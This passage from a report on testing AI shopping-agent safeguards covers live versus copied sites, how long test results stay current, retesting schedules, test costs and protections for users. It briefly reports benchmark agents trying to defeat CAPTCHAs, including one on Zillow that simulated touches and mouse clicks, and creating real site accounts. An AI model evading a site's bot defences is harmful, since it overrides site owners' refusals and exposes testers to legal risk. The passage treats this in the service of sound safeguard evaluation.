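Most testers don't have such arrangements with the sites their agents visit. Retailers differ in how much access they give shopping agents, and Amazon blocks outside companies' agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). A site's terms may forbid automated visits or false account details, and continuing after the site has refused an agent increases the tester's legal risk, though the law varies between countries. It is also unclear who is liable when an agent makes an unauthorised purchase, as Roberts notes, so a tester should be ready to cover any loss.

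Some site owners would object to how ClawBench tests agents. Its rules require agents to attempt any CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out. On Zillow, one agent tried to get past such a check by simulating touches and mouse clicks. NAIL Group lists account creation among the actions the software blocks, but also says that agents normally register during a run. At least one agent created a Doodle account, so a test can leave real accounts behind even if it places no orders.

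A single run puts little load on a site. Sonnet 4.6's runs produced a median of 710 network requests, compared with 777 for people. The burden comes from repeated runs and from agents that get stuck, such as one that performed 1,204 actions on Airbnb before it ran out of time. A tester can reduce this burden by limiting the number of runs, stopping when a site refuses the agent, deleting accounts afterwards and never reserving scarce items such as concert tickets.

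Identifying the test agent openly is fairer to the site, but it may change the result because the site may treat the agent differently. Visa advises merchants to be able to recognise approved agents so that they can offer them a separate experience and block other automated visitors. The tester can ask the site's operator to send the agent the ordinary page, which is another reason to seek permission first.

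### Live tests or simulated ones?

Researchers who test on live sites argue that copies leave out too much. For this reason, the benchmark described in Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* runs its tasks on 136 live sites instead of saved pages. Zhang and colleagues argue that copies lack the instability and variety of real sites, and note that Sonnet 4.6 scored far lower on ClawBench than on established benchmarks. But its ClawBench score was 23.6 percentage points higher with another harness, so the sites' realism probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

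The main argument for copies is that a tester can repeat the test exactly. If a safeguard does worse on a live site a month later, the cause could be the safeguard, a redesign or an A/B test. A copy has a stable answer key and never blocks access. The tester can also reset it, so a test can include the deletions, chained steps and account changes that ClawBench leaves out. A copy can have several versions, as in TimeWarp, but only those its designer thought of.

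Live results can be fairly stable over a short period. TIGER-AI-Lab reports that two independent runs of the same model on the 130 tasks scored within two percentage points of each other. This result doesn't show whether scores would stay stable after a redesign.

A model can give inconsistent results even when the scenario is fixed. In Visa's test, models passed 57.2% of attempts overall but passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. The remaining 23 percentage points must come from model-scenario pairs with one or two passes. Each of these pairs passed at most two of its three attempts, so they make up at least 34.5% of all pairs (23 ÷ ⅔). A tester therefore has to repeat runs on a copy too.

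Access is a more serious problem for live tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures and found that bot defences had blocked the agent in eight of them. Sites with strict defences will therefore contribute few results.

Good records partly make up for the lost repeatability. ClawBench saves a video, screenshots, the network traffic, the agent's messages and its browser actions, so other researchers can judge a run again after the site has changed. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that the agent may have the only record of the terms a shop displayed when the agent decided to buy.

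A developer can use a few live runs to check whether a copy of a site still matches the original. If the live site's final page or terminal request differs from the copy's, the miss rate measured on the copy may no longer apply to that site, and the developer should update the copy before running a larger test. Showing with 95% confidence that a safeguard's miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a miss, which is much easier to do on a copy than on someone else's shop.

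## Can retesting keep up with the rate of change?

Monthly retesting can keep a safeguard's result current most of the time if the agent uses one interface that rarely changes. It works much less well for a task that runs through ten interfaces. The delay between a change and the next completed test is the exposure window. Retesting more often shortens this window but can't protect the first user who acts after a change, and it costs more because a convincing test needs hundreds of runs.

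### How long a result stays current

Suppose an interface changes at random moments at a constant average rate of *r* changes a day, and a developer tests the safeguard every *T* days. The chance that the interface is still unchanged *t* days after a test is e^(−*rt*). Averaging this over the *T* days gives the share of time for which the latest result is current:

share current = (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

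Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* derives this formula for search engines, which store copies of web pages and must revisit the originals. A test result from before a change is like an outdated copy.

The formula implies that if a developer tests as often as the interface changes on average, the result is current only 63% of the time, because some changes come soon after a test. Keeping it current 80% of the time takes slightly more than two tests per change. Testing at regular intervals also helps, since the same number of tests at random times would lower the 63% to 50%.

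The official MCP registry provides a rate for an example. About 11.9% of its records changed within 30 days, so:

1 − e^(−30*r*) = 0.119, which gives *r* = 0.0042 changes a day

That is one change about every 237 days. If a task uses ten interfaces that change independently at this rate, one of them will change about every 24 days on average, and any of those changes could affect the result for the whole task.

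| Time between tests | One interface | Task using ten interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.8% | 98% |
| 7 days | 99% | 87% |
| 30 days | 94% | 57% |
| 90 days | 83% | 26% |

To keep the ten-interface result current 95% of the time, the developer would have to test about every two and a half days.

### Where the constant rate misleads

A test counts as current here if the registry record hasn't changed since the test, but many edits to a record have no effect on a safeguard. In 30 days, 3.3% of records had a change to the server's description. If only those changes count, monthly tests of ten interfaces are current 85% of the time instead of 57%. But a tool can also change while its registry record stays the same, so neither figure is a reliable bound.

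The ten interfaces may not change independently either. If one company runs them all and always updates them together, the monthly figure is 94%, the same as for a single interface.

Records change at very different rates on different servers, so the constant rate predicts that 31% of records will have changed by day 89, but Bharti measured only 19%. If one typical server is tested quarterly, the measured shares imply that a result is current about 87% of the time, compared with 83% under the constant rate.

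Over short periods, however, the constant rate underestimates change. On a typical day, 1.47% of records changed, more than three times the predicted 0.42%. The 87% for weekly tests of ten interfaces is therefore probably too high. A developer with a log of changes to the agent's own services should use that log instead of a registry average.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how test results change over time. The benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip, and its scoring program checks an agent's claims against the web pages the agent cites. The researchers scored one saved set of answers three times. The average score was 69.0% at first, 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. Because the answers hadn't changed, the researchers attribute the drop to changes on the web.

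Three agents showed no systematic decline in scores when run afresh 30 days apart. An agent can therefore score equally well in two tests a month apart even though many of its earlier answers are no longer correct. These scores measure answer quality, not whether a safeguard works, and mostly reflect changes in content.

### Which interfaces to test most often

Testing an interface nine times as often because it changes nine times as often may be worse than testing all interfaces equally often. Cho and Garcia-Molina showed that visiting web pages in proportion to their rates of change is never better than visiting them all equally often, and is worse whenever those rates differ.

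In their example, one page changes nine times a day and another once a day. The table shows the formula's results for three ways of dividing ten daily visits between the two pages.

| Visits to the fast page and the slow page | Fast page current | Slow page current | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1, in proportion to changes | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 and 5, equally | 46% | 91% | 69% |
| 7 and 3, close to the best division | 56% | 85% | 71% |

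A visit to the fast page is soon out of date because the page changes again in less than three hours on average. A visit to the slow page stays useful for about a day. With only one visit a day, the best choice is to skip the fast page and visit the slow one.

The difference between visiting policies was much larger with rates of change estimated from real websites. For a search engine that averages one visit per page per month, Cho and Garcia-Molina predicted that 12% of copies would be current if visits were proportional to how often each page changed, 57% if all pages were visited equally often, and 62% with the best division of visits. Most of the proportional visits went to pages that changed every day.

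This is consistent with the finding that rechecking the MCP servers with the most past changes catches more changes than rechecking random ones. That finding is based on the number of changed servers detected, while the formula measures how long a test result stays current. Rechecking a server that changes daily easily catches a change, but the new test result may be out of date the next day.

A safeguard tester shouldn't simply skip interfaces that change too often to test, as a search engine might skip pages, because one of those interfaces may be the one that takes payments. If the developer can't retest an interface as fast as it changes, the agent should need a person's approval before taking irreversible actions there.

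Cho and Garcia-Molina also considered how to minimise the time that copies have been out of date, a goal closer to the exposure window. In one example, five pages change one to five times a day, and the schedule allows five visits a day in total. The best schedule visits each page between 0.84 and 1.09 times a day. Testing every interface equally often is therefore a reasonable start. The developer can then test interfaces more often if a failure there would do more harm. In Cho and Garcia-Molina's preliminary analysis, a page that matters twice as much deserves more visits, but not necessarily twice as many.

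### What a convincing test costs

If a safeguard has a miss rate of 1%, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is 0.99ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% at 299 trials, so about 300 trials without a miss are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

Medical researchers use the same reasoning when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, uses the rule of three, which puts the approximate upper limit on the side-effect rate at 3/*n*. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. For a safeguard, this means counting only the runs that reached the step where it should act. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula that also covers other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the number of trials needed rises from 299 to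 459.

In ClawBench, Zhang and colleagues paid an average of $7.51 a task to run Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table applies this price to tests of different sizes.

| Upper limit on the miss rate | Trials without a miss | Cost at $7.51 each |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | $75 |
| 5% | 59 | $443 |
| 1% | 299 | $2,245 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $22,492 |

So a test at the 1% level costs about $2,250 in model usage for each version of an interface, or $22,500 for ten interfaces. These figures exclude staff time.

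The real cost is higher because many runs stop before the final request. If 55% of runs reach it, as they did for Claude Opus 4.7 on ClawBench's second set of tasks, the developer needs about 550 runs, which would cost about $4,100 at the same price per run.

A safeguard can also fail the test by bad luck. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets the 1% standard, yet it has a 78% chance of missing at least once in 299 trials. A test that allows one miss needs 473 trials. To pass reliably, a safeguard needs a true miss rate far below 1%.

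The other seven models in ClawBench cost between $0.11 and $3.34 a task, and using GLM-5, at $0.64, would reduce the cost of 300 runs to $192. These prices are from April 2026 and will change. But a developer can't just substitute a cheaper agent, because it may take other routes and trigger the safeguard at different moments. Zhang and colleagues note that the cost of live runs limited how many trials they could repeat.

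Small tests are still useful after a change. Ten trials can't show that a safeguard is good, but they would almost certainly reveal a 60% miss rate like that of the one-click button in the earlier example. A developer can run ten trials within hours and start the full test only if the safeguard passes them.

### Calendar tests, change-triggered tests or both

On a calendar schedule, testers run tests at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed. On a change-triggered schedule, they run tests when a monitor reports a change. A mixed schedule combines the two.

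The table compares them for one interface that changes about 1.5 times a year, the registry's rate. It assumes a full test costs $2,250 and takes a day, and an automatic daily check detects 80% of changes. The 80% detection rate and the one-day duration are invented.

| Schedule | Average exposure window | Longest exposure window | Full tests a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 16 days | 31 days | 12 | $27,000 |
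| Weekly | 4.5 days | 8 days | 52 | $117,000 |
| Change-triggered | 1.5 days for detected changes | no limit for missed changes | about 1 | $2,800 |
| Change-triggered and monthly | 4.4 days | 31 days | about 13 | $30,000 |

The mixed schedule has almost the same average window as weekly testing at about a quarter of the cost. The average overstates its benefit, though, because the schedule is no faster than monthly testing for silent changes, which monitors tend to miss and a safeguard is least likely to catch.

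In the checkout example, about 128 purchases a month went through without a question after the shop added its one-click button, or roughly four a day. At that rate, about 68 such purchases would go through in a 16-day window, about 19 in a 4.5-day window and about six in a 1.5-day window.

Search engines also have to work with unreliable notices of change. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) presents evidence that notices from sitemaps (a site's own lists of its pages), web servers and the networks that deliver web content are noisy, and it adapts the visiting schedule to allow for this. Because such notices can be unreliable, a safeguard tester needs calendar tests as well as alerts. A full test set off by a false alert would waste $2,250, so a comparison of schemas or a ten-trial test should come first.

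Kraishan found no tool definitions in the official MCP registry's records, so a monitor that checks only the registry can't detect when a definition changes. It would have to query the running server.

Bharti recommends rechecking each of the registry's descriptions when it changes, and also rechecking all of them at regular intervals. Checking only the changed descriptions would have taken about 39 checks a day. Checking all 19,000 or so records would add about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly, or 630 if done monthly. This is feasible because each check only reads a short text, but running a full safeguard test after each of the 39 daily changes would cost almost $88,000 a day.

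### How benchmark maintainers cope

People who maintain agent benchmarks face a similar problem, and several have published their methods. They want to know whether a task still works, which is easier to establish than whether a safeguard still works.

Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONATRAIL*, describe the most economical procedure. Their benchmark tests whether web agents can use a person's browsing history, and it has 2,524 queries on 317 websites. Before each round of evaluation, the maintainers check the queries as follows:

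1. A program replays recorded browsing sessions for the query on the live site, without using a language model. If at least three replays reach their recorded final pages, the query stays.
2. Otherwise, a language model receives a version of the query that names the exact target, and tries to find another way to complete the task. If it succeeds, the query also stays.
3. If both checks fail, the maintainers try to revive the query by changing its target, for example to a newly available product that fits the same preference.
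4. They exclude queries that they can't repair, and publish a dated version of the benchmark with a list of the exclusions.

The first step takes almost no work, so most of the effort goes to queries whose sites have changed. A safeguard tester could use the same order but would have to interpret the results differently. A successful replay shows that the old route still exists, but the shop may also have added a new one. If the model finds another way to complete a task, the benchmark can keep the query, but the tester must test the safeguard again on that route. The tester must also stop any replay of a purchase before the terminal request.

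Other maintainers rely on people. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long search tasks, promises periodic reviews and asks its users to report problems. If a website change makes a task much harder or impossible, the maintainers will update the task or replace it with a similar one.

Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, modelled their policy on that one. Their benchmark, KNOWS, has agents research a topic online and produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation. The maintainers keep a list of 23 web addresses and 20 tasks that depend on data from websites, which they have committed to checking by hand. They will compare automatic checks with the manual ones and switch only once the automatic checks are consistently accurate. They also archive old versions of the benchmark so that earlier results can still be interpreted.

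Neither policy specifies how often reviews will take place. Replacing tasks is also slow. Each KNOWS task took an estimated 9 to 18 hours of expert work to create, so replacing all 20 listed tasks would take 180 to 360 hours.

Both benchmarks reduce maintenance by using tasks that an agent can complete on any of several websites. A safeguard tester can't do this, because the agent's users shop on particular sites.

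Automated audits can help, but they need human review. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for defects in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Although the benchmark's developers had checked it extensively before release, 28 tasks needed repair. Twelve of these (43%) had stopped working properly because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a public API.

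The AI auditors detected 71% of the tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, but 43% of the tasks they flagged were not repaired. The cheaper auditors often disagreed about which tasks had been affected by outside changes. Buchanan and colleagues therefore detect such changes by rerunning each task's known correct solution, which only catches changes that break the solution or its scoring.

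The repairs raised some agents' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points and lowered the scores of the two weakest agents. For tasks affected by outside changes, the maintainers removed the dependency where they could and otherwise froze it at one version. This keeps scores comparable, but it would defeat the purpose of a safeguard test on a live service, because users would still encounter the new version.

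Researchers can also keep relying on decisions about expired tasks after the evidence for them is out of date. *RMSWeb* (2026), a study of how to train web agents, drops 55 WebVoyager tasks and bases its selection on Browser Use's, which Akkil and colleagues had criticised. The study does refresh outdated dates, and it runs all its models in the same period so that changes to the sites affect them about equally. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the scores still become outdated as the sites change.

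Ishmam and Marino considered measuring the effect of website changes by repeating tests on live sites over a long period. They judged this essentially impractical, so they built their six versions of each site instead.

### What can protect users during the exposure window

Bharti's scanner of MCP servers shows how a running system can handle outdated results. After finding outdated verdicts in it, Bharti made three changes:

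- The scanner compares each verdict with the current description whenever someone reads it, and marks a mismatch as stale. A failing verdict still counts as failing.
- It refuses to judge registry data more than 24 hours old.
- It regularly rechecks the whole catalogue.

An agent's developer could attach a hash of the tested interface and an expiry date to each safeguard test result. The expiry date would account for changes that the hash can't detect. If the hash no longer matched or the date had passed, the agent would treat the interface as untested and ask before every irreversible action there. A failed result would continue to apply until a new test succeeded.

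Asking more often works only if the questions are rare enough for people to read, and on a busy agent with ten interfaces they may not be. Some other protections don't depend on the user's attention or on recognising the new interface:

- A spending cap enforced by the card issuer, at the earlier example's $50 a day, limits the loss to $800 in a 16-day window, or $1,550 in a 31-day one.
- A delay before a message leaves the user's own mail system gives the user time to cancel it, whatever the agent intended.
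- A backup outside the service lets the user recover a file even if the service starts deleting files permanently.
- Keeping an API call on a tested version prevents some changes from reaching the agent, provided that the service supports old versions and doesn't alter them.

These measures also have gaps. A spending cap doesn't protect private information, and a backup can't recall a message that someone has read.

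More frequent testing can't close the remaining gap, because a change may take effect immediately, while a test takes time. The agent in the checkout example makes a purchase about every 43 minutes. Suppose its developer detects a redesign the moment it happens and starts 300 trials, ten at a time. If each trial takes 30 minutes, the time limit in ClawBench, the test takes 15 hours, during which the agent makes about 21 purchases. If the developer tests once a day, the redesign may go live a minute after one test ends and remain untested until the next one starts.

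Software caches, which keep copies of data so that programs can read it faster, have the same limitation. Many discard each copy after a fixed time. *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* (Mao, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed times are impractical for applications that need very fresh data, and proposes an adaptive policy.

For an irreversible action, the developer can suspend the agent as soon as a monitor reports a change and resume only after retesting. This protects users from changes the monitor detects, but in this example the agent can't make purchases for 15 hours. If the monitor misses a change, only a limit that already applies when the agent acts, such as the issuer's cap, can reduce the harm.
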